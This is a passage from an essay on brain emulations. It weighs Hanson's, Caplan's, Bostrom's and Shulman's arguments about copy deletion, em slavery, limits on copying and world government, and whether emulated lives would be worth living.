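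Hanson answered that Armstrong seemed to think the typical animal life and the typical human life in history had not been worth living. If so, Hanson said, Armstrong must see himself as a rare exception, and might wonder whether his existence justified all his ancestors had suffered to produce him. Hanson suggested that what Armstrong would most want from the future was for change to slow down enough that people very much like him stayed in charge.

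Armstrong replied that he would prefer those past lives to have been better, "rather than there were more of them." He wanted plenty of change, with more excitement, freedom and fun, but not a world with little individual choice, a great deal of death and possibly a lot of pain. He would happily accept a future without mathematicians, men, academics or white people, and without himself or any copy of him, if that avoided the Malthusian one.

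That refutes the charge that Armstrong only wants more people like himself. He doesn't fully answer Hanson's question, which was whether a poor farmer's life was better than no life, but he doesn't need to. You can be glad that your great-grandmother lived and still not want your daughter to have the same life when a better one is possible. Offered 10 billion people with good lives or a trillion with barely good ones, Armstrong would take the 10 billion, even if the trillion had more welfare in total. His reply doesn't settle what we should choose if the only alternative to the trillion is nobody at all.

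Hanson reminds readers that most of our ancestors were poor. Responding on Econlib, Caplan thought a middle-class parent would feel worse on hearing that their child would share the fate of almost every animal that ever lived.

In the same discussion between Armstrong and Hanson, someone suggested that Armstrong must find his life worth living because he was still alive. A middle-aged translator, who did boring technical work but loved their husband and cat, then wondered whether their own 56 years had contained more good than bad, and couldn't tell. If anyone had proposed creating another person to live the same life, the translator would have asked why on earth they wanted to. Yet the translator had no plans to die and was looking forward to a holiday.

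People who already exist have attachments and plans, and usually a fear of dying, so they can have good reasons to continue a life they would not choose to start. Copying an em starts a new life, so the em's wish to keep running is weaker evidence than it looks that making it was a good idea.

### Ending copies

Alexander's examples illustrate Armstrong's complaint about death. In one, a hospital lets an em surgeon have a good night's sleep and then saves a copy. The surgeon operates until it gets tired, then the hospital deletes it and starts a fresh copy. With 12-hour shifts around the clock, one surgical post would use up 730 copies a year. In another example, thousands of copies pool their retirement savings, then one chosen at random retires rich and the rest disappear.

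Hanson told Armstrong that almost any competitive scenario contains a lot of death if we define death broadly enough. He added that individuals wouldn't necessarily feel terror often, because that depends on their psychology and how they think about death. He is probably right about the terror, but people who object to killing usually care about what the victim loses, so the victim's calm would not make it acceptable to them.

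People disagree about how much a copy loses when others share nearly all its memories, and the objection to spurs is no stronger than the case that they lose something. It would be harder to excuse the ending of an em who has lived for fifty years since it was last copied, because it has friends and memories that nobody else shares. Like a farmer who starves after a bad harvest, such an em may have to stop running if it loses its job in a recession and can't pay for its hardware, and most people would call that a death.

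### Would ems be slaves?

Hanson argues in the book that employers rarely use pain today, which suggests that it doesn't motivate people well in advanced jobs. Caplan replied in June 2016 that employers avoid using pain because their workers would quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit and feared execution if they failed, and Caplan thinks the fear worked. An em also can't quit if its owner controls its hardware.

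When Hanson asked for the full argument, Caplan gave it in five steps:

1. Most humans would not see ems as human, so the law would not protect them.
2. Humans would at first decide which brains to copy and what conditions the copies wake up in. Without moral or legal barriers they would follow their own interests, and slavery would be one of their options.
3. Those barriers aside, the only selfish reason not to enslave workers is that owners don't know what each worker can do.
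4. Copying solves that problem. An owner can run a few dozen copies with life-or-death incentives, see what they achieve, and threaten all the others with terrible pain unless they match it.
5. Humans would stay in control. Kinder treatment would cost more as ems multiplied, and ems selected for docility would be unlikely to rebel.

Caplan concluded that a large majority of ems would effectively be slaves with little human personality. He thought this would be a great outcome, because humans would be fabulously rich and ems would feel no more than paper does in a shredder. Anyone who thinks ems would feel pain should draw the opposite conclusion from the same forecast.

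The first step depends on how much sympathy people would have for ems. Caplan (Econlib, 2016) expects them to feel less than they do for other mammals, and closer to what they feel for video game characters. His evidence is the television series *The Twilight Zone*, where characters' attitudes change at once when they learn that someone who looks human is a machine. A reader replied with a short story about a man racked with guilt for hurting a small robot that shrieked and bled. Neither work of fiction helps much in predicting how courts would treat a software copy of someone's wife.

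Hanson has a better reply, which he makes in *Caplan Debate Status* on Overcoming Bias. Scanning would destroy the brains of the first people scanned, so he argues that they would either be volunteers who believe ems are human and expect decent treatment, or be killed against their will. That makes it hard to believe that nobody would care about ems at the start. But whoever later gets hold of the file wouldn't be bound by what the volunteer expected.

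Hanson also summarised his reading on the economics of slavery in *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias. Under what he calls full control, slaves decided almost nothing and worked under threat of pain, as in galleys and cotton fields. Slaves in homes and skilled trades more often controlled the details of their work and kept some of what they earned. Others owed their owner a fixed sum or a share of their income but chose their own jobs and homes. Some bought their freedom, or had friends who bought it for them.

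Full control suits work that an overseer can easily check. Hanson expects most em jobs to be complex, so frightened workers would do them badly and could sabotage them. Ordinary debt would give an investor nearly as much income as full control, with less trouble. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson wrote that he had used dozens of articles on productivity for his book, and that none suggested robot-like workers or tortured slaves did best in modern jobs. Caplan wasn't persuaded, because very little of that research includes slaves.

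Hanson's historical argument is weaker. He wrote that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, and put their share at about 10 per cent in the Roman Empire and the American South. The economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objected that Hanson's review was too quick and that some of its statements were wrong. In the comments on Overcoming Bias, Hanson explained that the 10 per cent was for the whole United States, where slaves were not evenly spread. The share in the South was much higher. In any case, past shares are a poor guide to ems, because owners used to get most of their slaves through war, whereas an em's owner could copy one.

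The invented lawyers help to show when slavery would be profitable. With 4,000 em lawyers, an owner who took all the pay would gain $45,000 a year from each slave. With 400,000, the owner would gain nothing unless fear made the slave produce more than a free worker. The owner would also have to pay for guards and monitoring. Owners would therefore be most tempted to use slaves in the early years, when wages are still high, humans are in charge and the law may not be ready.

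Monitoring is another difficulty for Caplan. In a comment on Caplan's post, Peter McCluskey noted that a human owner who checks on the workers once a day would leave typical ems alone for about three of their own years at a time. Owners could use em overseers, but McCluskey expects em managers to have as much empathy for their workers as human managers do. Caplan could reply that owners would choose unsympathetic overseers, as he says happened with field slaves. An owner who found one suitably cruel overseer could then copy that one too.

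The two economists disagree even more about docility. Caplan thinks owners would choose people who obey without being hurt, because torture costs money. Hanson says employers today don't put much emphasis on docility, and neither did slave buyers. When Caplan checked claims from five random pages of the book, he judged 80 per cent of them wrong. Hanson's count from the same list was 63 per cent, and only about 31 per cent if ems were not robot-like. Their disagreement over the book is therefore largely about whether ems would be robot-like.

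Docility also changes the moral objection. Terrified workers suffer, which is reason enough to condemn their treatment. But servants who want only to serve may not suffer at all, so the objection to making them has to appeal to choice, or to what a human life should contain. Alexander thinks that giving bosses control over their workers' reward centres, the parts of the brain that produce pleasure and motivation, would be worse than slavery, under which workers can at least resent their orders.

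Caplan has not shown that most ems would be slaves, but Hanson concedes enough to worry anyone inclined to refuse an em society. He thinks full control would probably be the most efficient arrangement for some em jobs, if the law allowed it. He says that copies of a single productive slave could then fill a whole sector, and that he can't offer much assurance about future attitudes to slavery. He estimates that about 0.3 per cent of people are slaves today. The same share of a trillion ems would be 3 billion.

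### What better rules could change

Most of these objections are to cut-throat competition among ems, and would not apply to every em society. If a law held the number of lawyers at 4,000, each could work half the week and still earn several times what it cost to run. It could have a family of some kind, change careers or spend a year doing little. Armstrong's complaint about a world with little choice would mostly disappear, and so would the comparison with the second violinist.

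The law could also ban short-lived copies, or require anyone who makes a copy to pay for its retirement. Either rule would be expensive, since employers save so much by using short-lived copies, and a country with such a law would struggle to compete against one without it.

Slavery is harder to rule out. Human slaves needed food and space and could run away, but an em would fit in a file, and anyone with a stolen copy and a powerful enough computer could torment it in secret. Good enforcement would make this rarer but could hardly prevent every case. People who think no benefit could justify that risk therefore have a reason to refuse even a well-run em society.

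The lack of a biological body or ordinary parenthood is a weak reason to refuse an em society. Many people can't have children or have lost the use of most of their body, and few of us think their lives are not worth having. But no law could give ems these things, so anyone who thinks a life must have them will reject every em society.

Someone who wants to refuse an em society can accept all this and still doubt that anyone could enforce the rules. Hanson lends some support to this doubt, since he thinks that limiting the number of ems would take something close to a world government. If nobody can limit copying once it begins, allowing the first ems means accepting the competitive society that follows. Anyone who finds that society intolerable should then try to stop uploading before it starts, but would have much less reason to do so if limits could work.

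## The case for allowing uploads but restraining competition

People who want to restrain competition among ems would still allow uploading, which would let a dying mathematician, for instance, go on thinking in software. They object to a world in which ems who give up everything for work can always push out ems who don't. Preventing that would take an authority or agreement strong enough to limit competition, so they have to show that such an arrangement could exist and would not be worse than what it prevents.

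### Why Bostrom thinks local limits fail

The main argument for restraint comes from Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), published twelve years before Hanson's book. It starts from the possibility that whatever multiplies fastest is something nobody values. Our tastes for jokes, music and friendship helped our ancestors leave descendants, but they may not help an upload. Competition might instead favour minds that do nothing but drudgery, or systems with nobody conscious in them. Bostrom says we have no strong reason to expect this or to rule it out, and asks what we could do if competition did lead there.

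One response is that fitter types deserve to inherit the world. Bostrom replies that if a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter, but the outcome would still be bad.

It would not be enough for most ems to choose a balanced life. Hanson's point about evaders of a copying ban applies here too, and a participant in the online reading group *Superintelligence 18* pointed out that the faster copiers need only a small advantage. If 99 per cent of ems keep their numbers constant while the other group grows by 10 per cent in each generation, the faster-growing group will be the majority after 49 generations.

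Bostrom also doesn't think anyone could stop the fast-multiplying types from appearing. A computer can catch copying errors by checking each copy against the original before running it. But ems also change as they age, learn, pick up ideas and install new abilities, and nobody could foresee all the results. Preventing every such change would require a society without experiment or reform, which Bostrom thinks would be bad in itself. Besides, some people alive today would happily give up their leisure to make many copies of themselves, and he sees no ethical way to remove them. He suggests that a cautious upload could put a trusted copy in charge of its upgrades, with the power to reverse any that the upload would not have approved of beforehand. This might protect ems who want protection, but the ambitious ones would have no reason to use it.

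### Changing what competition rewards

If society can't keep out the fast-multiplying types, its remaining option is to change which types do best. Bostrom would rather do this with taxes and subsidies than with bans, because some of the activities he worries about are also very productive. His example is a tax on uploads that outsource parts of their thinking, and a similar tax could protect leisure.

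The invented lawyers show how it might work. Copying stopped at 400,000 lawyers, when the full-time wage had fallen to the $5,000 a year it costs to run one. A lawyer who worked three quarters of the time would earn $3,750 and could not pay for her hardware. Suppose her city takes 30 per cent of the pay of any lawyer who never takes time off. Copying then stops when the full-time wage is about $6,670, because a lawyer who works three quarters of the time earns just enough at that wage to keep running. A lawyer who works all the time keeps about $4,670 after tax, which does not cover her running costs. Lawyers therefore have to take time off to survive, and the tax raises almost no money because hardly anyone pays it.

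With the same invented demand, giving the lawyers leisure means the city has 300,000 of them instead of 400,000, and their total pay is $1.5 billion instead of $2 billion. They are still poor, because copying continues until lawyers with leisure earn only their running costs. To make them well off, the city would have to limit their numbers too.

Bostrom would restrain unfeeling or work-obsessed systems only if they threaten to take over the resources that flourishing minds live on. He would not tax them all out of existence, because robots that feel nothing could make those minds richer.

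He also considers leaving ems to pay for their own leisure, but gives three reasons this might not be enough. The more productive types might rob the others, or get governments to pass laws in their favour. Ems who value leisure might change their minds over time, or have descendants who don't value it. And a million people might all want flourishing minds to exist in the distant future, yet each might spend nothing on it because one contribution makes so little difference.

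A single country could tax and subsidise as it liked, but Bostrom argues that it would then face competition from other countries. Suppose two cities start at equal size, and the unrestrained one doubles every four weeks while the restrained one doubles every five. After 40 weeks, the first has grown 1,024-fold and the second 256-fold, so the first is four times as large. After 80 weeks it is 16 times as large. The restrained city might anticipate this and drop its rules long before a rival overran it.

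Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making body at the top, could keep such rules in force. A singleton could leave most of life unregulated, and it could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers, an overwhelmingly powerful machine, or even a shared moral code that includes its own enforcement.

The argument is weakest where it moves from falling behind to losing everything. A city one sixteenth the size of its neighbour might still govern itself, as small countries do today. Bostrom doubts that it could keep its property forever. He adds that even if the city survived, the outcome would be a disaster, because resources that could have supported flourishing minds would go to other things. But someone who mainly wants some ems to have a decent place to live could settle for the small city.

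### Limits, incomes and votes

Suppose a government promises each of its million ems $10,000 a year. This costs $10 billion out of yearly revenue of $100 billion. Revenue doubles every four weeks, but the number of ems doubles every week. After four weeks, the promise costs $160 billion a year out of $200 billion. A week later it costs $320 billion, more than the revenue of about $238 billion. Bostrom made the general point in 2004, and *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes claims on such payments as "effectively insatiable" when copying is free.

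A participant in the reading group proposed treating each clan, rather than each copy, as a "citizen unit". Every unit would have the same number of votes, a basic income (perhaps a fixed share of the economy) and the right to run its own affairs. A clan that made more copies would have to support them from the same income, so copying could not bankrupt the state.

However, paying clans does not guarantee anything to individual ems. Suppose 100 clans receive $1 million a year each. Ninety of them have 10 members, who get $100,000 each. The other ten have 200 members, who get $5,000 each, just enough to keep running. Of the 2,900 ems in this society, 2,000 live at subsistence, even though every clan received the same income and followed the rules. Another participant raised this objection, and only a limit on copies within each clan would answer it.

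Votes present a similar problem. If every em has a vote, a politician can win an election by copying supporters. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) say in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once people can mass-produce minds that support any cause, a society must either regulate their creation or abandon the rule of one person, one vote. Giving each clan one vote would make copying supporters pointless. But each member of a clan of a million would have a millionth of a vote, however different it had become from the other members. People would also want to found new clans, since each would bring another vote and another income.

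The scheme therefore depends on who may leave a clan. A family of copies can swamp an election if its members are free to split off into clans of their own, but a clan can trap its members if they aren't free to leave. The proposer suggested a yearly quota for new clans, tied to economic growth. Ems who missed out, even those fleeing abuse, would have to stay in their old clan or run extremely slowly until a place opened. It would be better to let ems move to any clan that accepts them, as the proposer also suggested, although an em that no clan wanted would still be stuck.

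Clans in this proposal could delete their own members. An objector asked how the law could then forbid abuse, since the threat of deletion would control most people. The proposer wanted something like child protection services, with foster clans for ems who needed rescuing. The proposer also thought that an em oppressed by its own copy could hardly complain, because it would have done the same in the copy's place. This is a poor argument, because two copies can have very different characters after fifty years apart, and someone who would abuse power still doesn't deserve to be abused.

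Whatever the rules are, clans that devote everything to competition might attack the others, hack them, or persuade them to adopt worse laws. The proposer assumed a monopoly of power that would keep order between clans. A critic replied that any system is feasible on that assumption, and that such a monopoly is a singleton again. Limits on copying are also hard to enforce, since an em clan could break them on a private computer or in another country. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would have to monitor private computers. They suggest a digital inspector that examines everything on a machine, reports whether a crime is taking place, and then discards its memory of the visit. This would make inspection much less intrusive, but they admit that wider use of cryptography could make some things easier to hide.

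### Three ways to avoid an evolutionary future

World government is one possible remedy, but there are others. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His example is farming, which spread because farmers tended to win fights over territory. Early farmers ate worse and had more disease than foragers, and nobody had chosen this way of life for humanity.

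Assadi thinks any one of three things could prevent such a future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but lead to outcomes people don't want. Independent states could agree not to use them. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its competitors and live as it liked. Bostrom's definition of a singleton is broad enough to include a stable alliance, so Assadi's main addition is strong defence, which would let the small restrained city survive beside its huge neighbour.

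If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these safeguards, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

If you put these at 60, 70 and 80 per cent, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 34 per cent, assuming that humanity neither goes extinct nor loses control to AI first. Putting all three at 50 per cent still gives 12.5 per cent. These are minimum figures because a world government could exist and still let competition run. Assadi wants to show how confident you would have to be in the safeguards to dismiss the danger, and he doesn't recommend particular numbers. He also doesn't define an evolutionary future as a bad one, so someone who accepts Hanson's case could agree with the estimate and not mind the outcome.

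Coordination without a government sometimes works. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots and moved one along each day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. They policed the system themselves. A boat in the wrong spot is easier to notice, though, than an extra copy of a mind on a server. States have also cooperated to limit CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But under a treaty on copying, each state would have to give up growth that might make it far more powerful than its neighbours within a year.

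Such a treaty also has to bind states after the balance of power has shifted. Assadi describes two countries that agree one of them would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by giving that country 60 per cent of the disputed resources, but those resources might make it strong enough to demand more. One remedy is for both sides to deposit large sums that they lose if they cheat. A more speculative remedy is to build "treaty bots", robots that enforce the agreement automatically.

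Each side would have to trust the robots' code, and a 2015 programming contest shows how hard that could be. The Underhanded C Contest, working with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, asked for software that would appear to verify nuclear warheads correctly but could be fooled. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. Experts can hide such a flaw even in a short program, and the code for a robot that polices a continent would be harder to check.

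Defence has protected an unusual way of life before. The Andamanese could keep foraging on their islands in the Indian Ocean because farmers' ships could not yet reach them. Em cities would probably be much harder to protect. Bostrom and Shulman point out that an attacker who kills a human population destroys the country's economy, whereas one who hacks or replaces a digital population can put its hardware to work. This makes conquest more tempting, so defence looks like the least promising of Assadi's safeguards for ems.

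### Could copies enforce the rules?

Ems might coordinate better than we do, because copies can share the same loyalties. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) describes groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Members would accept being deleted and replaced by fresh copies, as happens to Alexander's em surgeon, whereas ems who cared mainly about their own survival would try to escape. Frequent replacement also keeps loyalties fixed, because no copy runs long enough to change its mind.

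This could make restraint harder for a single country. Shulman expects superorganisms to be more productive than other ems, so a country that banned them might fall behind within weeks. Superorganisms might also be more willing to fight. He imagines a first strike that destroys the enemy but provokes retaliation that kills 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants. Ordinary citizens would each face a 90 per cent chance of death, while a superorganism would lose copies that it could replace once it had built more hardware.

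But the same loyalty could make a treaty enforceable. Suppose two rival states agree to limit copying. Each contributes copies to joint inspection teams, which work in both countries. The teams run inside a program whose code anyone can read, and every member can warn the world of a violation. Their messages are short and public, which makes it hard to pass on secrets. The inspectors are also regularly reset to an earlier saved state, so neither country has to worry that they will use what they saw to plan an attack.

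Inspection on this scale might be affordable. If the city had 4,000 lawyers earning $50,000 each, a 10 per cent tax would cover the $5,000 running cost of one inspector per lawyer. The city would have nothing to tax if there were 400,000 lawyers earning subsistence wages, so it could fund enforcement this way only if the limit on copying took effect before wages collapsed. These inspectors would also lose part of their lives whenever they returned to a saved state, which would concern anyone who thinks that ending a short-lived copy harms it.

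Hanson is unconvinced by the paper. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he writes that species and human organisations often achieve strong loyalty in small groups but much less in large ones. He argues that a clan that keeps returning to one master copy would also be slow to innovate, because the em that is best on average may be worse at each job than a specialist. He thinks property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the gains that Shulman wants from shared values. He says Shulman has shown at most that em organisations might be somewhat larger than ours.

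These are good reasons to doubt that superorganisms would merge into a world government on their own. They matter less to the inspection scheme, because an inspector has to be loyal and competent but needn't be inventive. Shulman himself thinks ems could develop quite inhuman values before they coordinated, so he recommends choosing the first emulations carefully, and testing and training them to be benevolent.

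### What global control could cost

Shulman acknowledges that the same inspectors could also enforce a permanent tyranny. Bostrom ends his paper with a similar warning, and says that whether anyone should promote a singleton now is a separate question. Assadi quotes Caplan on why a global totalitarian state might never fall. Its rulers would see no better society abroad, and they could let the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. They could survive by following the rule "Avoid all change." According to a Cato Institute essay on world government, people who were badly governed could also no longer move to another country.

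A minimal singleton, whose only law might be a limit on copying, would reduce this danger less than it seems. To enforce that law, it would have to inspect every computer able to run an em, and anyone who took over the inspectorate would have most of the power needed to rule as a tyrant.

Hanson also objects to a well-meaning world government. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he grants that it could prevent wars between states and deal with problems such as global warming. But he expects that, without outside rivals, it would fight over spoils and protect itself from critics, and that one mistake could ruin the whole world. He also worries that it would rot over time. Large software systems grow so tangled that their owners eventually replace them, older firms grow more slowly, and empires fall. These comparisons are suggestive but mixed, since Hanson notes that a firm's risk of dying doesn't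 seem to rise with age. He leaves it open whether a simple, modular world government could avoid decay.

He later described a different danger, that a world government might competently pursue the wrong goals. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he considers a world run by decision markets, which he had expected to make government more effective. If such a government aimed to last as long as possible while keeping residents happy, it might suppress every rival while the population comfortably shrank to nothing. This is a serious objection to choosing one goal and protecting it for ever, but a weaker objection to a body that only limits copying and lets people revise the limit.

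People who want restraint have to weigh these risks against the possibility that unrestrained competition would be irreversible too. Once all-work ems hold nearly all the hardware, nobody else may be strong enough to impose a limit. Bostrom thinks a singleton could allow a lot of experimentation at first because it could still intervene later. This power to intervene is an advantage only if the singleton's citizens can also correct or remove the people in charge.

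### What would show that restraint could work

A limit on copying ems would be easier to enforce if each em needed a lot of hardware. If early emulations needed as many chips as the 2026 memo on brain emulation suggested, inspectors could concentrate on large data centres, but if an em later fitted on a desktop computer, they would have to search almost everywhere. Engineers could test inspection methods before anyone uploads a person. One team could hide a large, forbidden program in a data centre while another tried to find it without learning the owner's other secrets. If the searchers repeatedly caught skilled cheats, that would be good evidence that a limit on copying could hold.

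Researchers could also measure how much output people lose when they keep a life outside work. In the example of the tax, a lawyer who took a quarter of her time off produced a quarter less. Hanson told Alexander that rest and wider interests often make workers more productive. If he is right, and a lawyer with free evenings produces only 2 per cent less than one without, a tax of just over 2 per cent would protect her and few people would bother to evade it. His defence of em life would then also be a reason to think that restraining competition would reduce output only slightly.

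Assadi points out a difficulty for anyone hoping to prevent an evolutionary future. The danger is greatest if deliberate decisions have little influence on history, but then a decision to prevent it probably won't have much influence either. A good test would be whether rival states keep an agreement that reduces their power and lets foreigners inspect their computers. They would need to pass this test before the first ems start work, because Hanson's em era lasts only a year or two of calendar time, and states could easily spend that long negotiating.

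## Would the lives be worth living?

The value of a limit on copying depends partly on how good em lives would be without one. A limit prevents a great deal of good if most ems would be busy and happy to be, but if most would be miserable, preventing those lives might justify inspecting every computer on Earth to enforce the limit.

Philosophers have three main accounts of what makes a life go well for the person who lives it. On the pleasure account, only how the life feels to that person matters. On the preference account, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. On the objective-list account, a good life contains certain things, such as knowledge, achievement, friendship, moral virtue and the appreciation of beauty, and a person can lack these and still feel fine. The choice between accounts seldom matters much in practice for humans, because those who do well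 by one usually do tolerably by the others, but it matters a lot for minds that an employer can select and adjust.

One of the invented em lawyers drafts contracts for 12 subjective hours a day in an office with a view of the sea, and earns barely more than she costs to run. Small changes in her mind are enough to make the accounts of well-being differ on whether her life is worth living.

| The lawyer | Pleasure | Preference | Objective list |
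|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys the work, wanted it and has close friends | Good | Good | Good |
| Dreads mistakes all day, but wants above all to win for her clients, and wins | Bad | Good | Fairly good |
| Is always cheerful, but longs to be a cellist and never will be | Good | Poor | Fairly good |
| Loves contracts, after a tweak that removed every other interest | Good | Good | Poor |

The tweaked lawyer is the most troubling case, because an employer might well profit from making her. Shulman and Bostrom describe a more extreme case, a digital mind whose only wish is that at least fourteen stars exist. On the simplest preference account, this mind has everything it could want. Some philosophers refuse to count unreasonable preferences, such as an obsession with counting the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns. But the lawyer's preferences are harder to call unreasonable, since drafting a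 sound contract takes skill and somebody needs the result. If anything is wrong with her life, it is what the life leaves out, and only the list account counts such omissions against a life.

The list account doesn't have to count against ems in general. Shulman and Bostrom break friendship down into loyalty, mutual understanding and a shared history, and suggest that digital minds could sustain more and deeper friendships than we do, for far longer. Clan members who have worked together for a subjective century might have such friendships. Shulman and Bostrom also cite a view that an achievement is worth more the more practical reasoning goes into it. By that standard, a lawyer who steers a case through ten years of appeals achieves a good deal, while a spur that checks one clause achieves very little, even if it checks it perfectly.

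### Would the most productive ems be happy?

On the pleasure account, whether ems' lives are worth living depends on how the average em feels at work. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) warns against judging this by imagining ourselves in the em's place. Most of us would be miserable if we had to work all the time and never saw our families again, but an em may not be like us.

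Surveys of people today are a slightly better guide. Bostrom reports that people around the world rate their happiness at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. When researchers ask how often people have recently felt various good and bad emotions, the balance is about 0.52 on a scale from minus 1 to 1. So most people are moderately happy. But those figures cover their whole lives, including evenings and weekends. Ems might work much harder, though they would not suffer illness, aches, hunger or bad smells.

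Bostrom thinks such comparisons are mostly irrelevant, because an em's owner could change its mood with the digital equivalent of drugs or brain surgery. The em's happiness would then depend mainly on which mood earned its owner the most. Hanson expects only a limited set of tweaks, which might rule out the most extreme moods. But employers would still copy the most productive people, along with their temperaments.

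An optimist could argue that moderate happiness has served humans well in most times and places, so it would probably serve ems too. Bostrom replies that what helped hunter-gatherers on the savannah may not help an altered mind in virtual reality. Perhaps cheerfulness evolved to attract friends, by signalling that a person is healthy, well liked and confident about the future. If so, evolution may have left us more cheerful than we need to be to get things done. An employer who only wants contracts checked has no use for that signal. The best mood for most jobs might be a sullen or anxious concentration on avoiding mistakes.

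Employers would have less use for some other unpleasant feelings. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves them nearly as much. This may be why our worst pains are stronger than our best pleasures. Boredom also weakens our pleasures. An em in a virtual office can't burn, so an employer would have little reason to keep severe pain. It would also have good reason to remove boredom, because a bored lawyer stops concentrating. Anxiety is harder to predict because a worried lawyer may catch more errors. Whether em work was pleasant might depend on whether worry made ems more productive.

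Hanson's doubts about pain as a way to motivate skilled workers give some grounds for hope. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, he also notes that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850. An em that works 12 hours a day, six days a week, works a similar 72 hours. This precedent shows that people can bear such hours but not that they enjoy them. Today's most productive people may also be anxious much of the time, even without any fear of torture.

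Bostrom sketches two extremes. An em might feel as if it were running up a steep treadmill, with no break until its death 49 years later, and wish it had never been born. Or joyful eagerness might turn out to be the best mood for work, and ems might spend their days in mountain palaces and beside blue lagoons. He doesn't claim to know which is closer to the truth. He thinks it would be very valuable for somebody to keep the power to intervene if things go badly, and that ems might need a way to end their existence if their lives become permanently worse than death.

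### Does wanting to go on show that a life is good?

If ems had that way out and hardly any took it, their lives might still not be good. Among humans, we could fairly infer that they were, but the inference could fail for uploads like Armstrong's, who are unhappy but love life anyway.

Suppose 1,000 people become ems and half of them are unhappy. Of these 1,000, 900 would want to go on only if they were happy, and 100 would want to go on however they felt, with happiness equally common in both groups. Then 550 ems want to go on, and 500 of them, or 91 per cent, are happy, so an em's wish to continue is good evidence that it is happy. But lending to an em that might quit is risky. If investors therefore copy only the 100 who would never quit, every em in the city will want to go on but still only half will be happy, so an em's wish to continue will no longer be evidence that it is happy.

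People can also want to keep living because they fear death. The personal essay *My attitude towards death* says it is hard to imagine what success in a career or a social life would look like over thousands of years, and concludes that most of the motive for avoiding death in the long term is fear. This fear could have evolved whether or not our ancestors enjoyed their lives, since an animal that clings to a bad life may still leave offspring. Ems would inherit it from the people scanned.

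The inference works better on the preference account, because an em that wants to go on living, and does, gets something it wants. But it may never get many other things it wants. And preferring life to death only ranks the two, just as someone can prefer losing a finger to losing a hand without wanting to lose either.

A better test would let ems refuse work without dying. Employers could offer them the same pay for a day's work or a day switched off, with a guarantee that they would wake up afterwards. An em that kept choosing to be off would presumably find its working day worse than nothing. The test would still miss ems that hate their work but feel compelled to do it.

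### Is ending a spur death or forgetting?

Whether ending a spur is more like killing it or more like making it forget an afternoon depends on what makes someone the same person over time.

Fight Aging!'s *The Slow Death of the Self* holds that a person is a particular brain or running process, so a copy of you is somebody else. On this view, you would die if surgeons replaced your brain quickly and in large pieces, even if a perfect duplicate carried on. Each spur would also be a new person who dies within hours. The two-hour copies of Hanson's em plumber would have about one death for every two hours lived, compared with one in 700,000 hours for a human who lives to 80.

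Shulman and Bostrom observe that such short-lived minds would be psychologically mature and could live long if somebody paid for the hardware. If dying young is a great loss for someone who could have lived long, these minds have an especially strong claim to more time. Death might also be bad apart from the time it takes away. A death only as bad as two pleasant hours are good would cancel out everything good in a plumber spur's life.

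Hanson thinks a person is a pattern of signals. In *Philosophy Kills*, part of a 2009 argument with Caplan about freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, he says that your body constantly replaces its atoms, and you don't notice because you only feel the signals between your cells. If doctors stopped those signals and restarted them, you would still think you were the same person. He sees no reason to mind if the signals restart in new parts. They could even restart in two sets of parts, each of which would feel that it was you. When Caplan asked whether Hanson would still be alive if someone uploaded him and then shot him, Hanson replied, "I'd say that I just got smaller."

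The blogger Holden Karnofsky agrees with much of this in *What counts as death*. If someone vaporised him and made a copy elsewhere, he would think of it as teleporting. But a person who teleports keeps every memory, while nobody remembers the spur's last two hours. People who think of a person as a pattern can call that a small loss, since we forget most of what happens to us and rarely mind.

In *What's Really Wrong With Cryonics*, Caplan objected that if people are whatever they define themselves as, Hanson needn't bother with freezing, since he could define himself as his Y-chromosome or his writings. Hanson answered that there are limits to what people can choose to identify with, and Caplan asked why he didn't try to overcome those limits with drugs or brain surgery. This barely weakens Hanson's argument about signals, which doesn't depend on choice, but it matters for ems because employers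 would favour those who identify with their clan and are untroubled when a copy ends. If identifying with something durable were enough for survival, anyone could live for as long as their writings did. So a spur's relaxed attitude can't make its ending harmless.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes an experience close to being a spur. He took sleeping pills that let him stay awake for an hour but left him with no memory of the second half. During that half-hour he remembered his past as usual, but nobody would later remember what he was thinking. He called this a psychological branch line. To pass on a decision made during that time, he had to write to himself as if to another person, and he once found such a letter under his razor.

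Few people would say that Parfit died when he fell asleep, so his example supports Hanson's comparison of a spur to a forgetful party guest. But Parfit also thought that his relation to himself the next day was in some respects like a relation to someone else. And while he had to fall asleep eventually, a spur can keep running alongside the em it came from for as long as somebody pays for the hardware.

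Whether someone survives may not be a yes-or-no question. First Things' *The Elephant in the Room* (2009) quotes a blogger named Julian, who made this point about the argument between Caplan and Hanson. He thought people were wrong to imagine a deep fact about survival that is separate from how they feel about it. If survival comes in degrees, a spur that is ended loses whatever it has come to remember, love and plan since it was copied.

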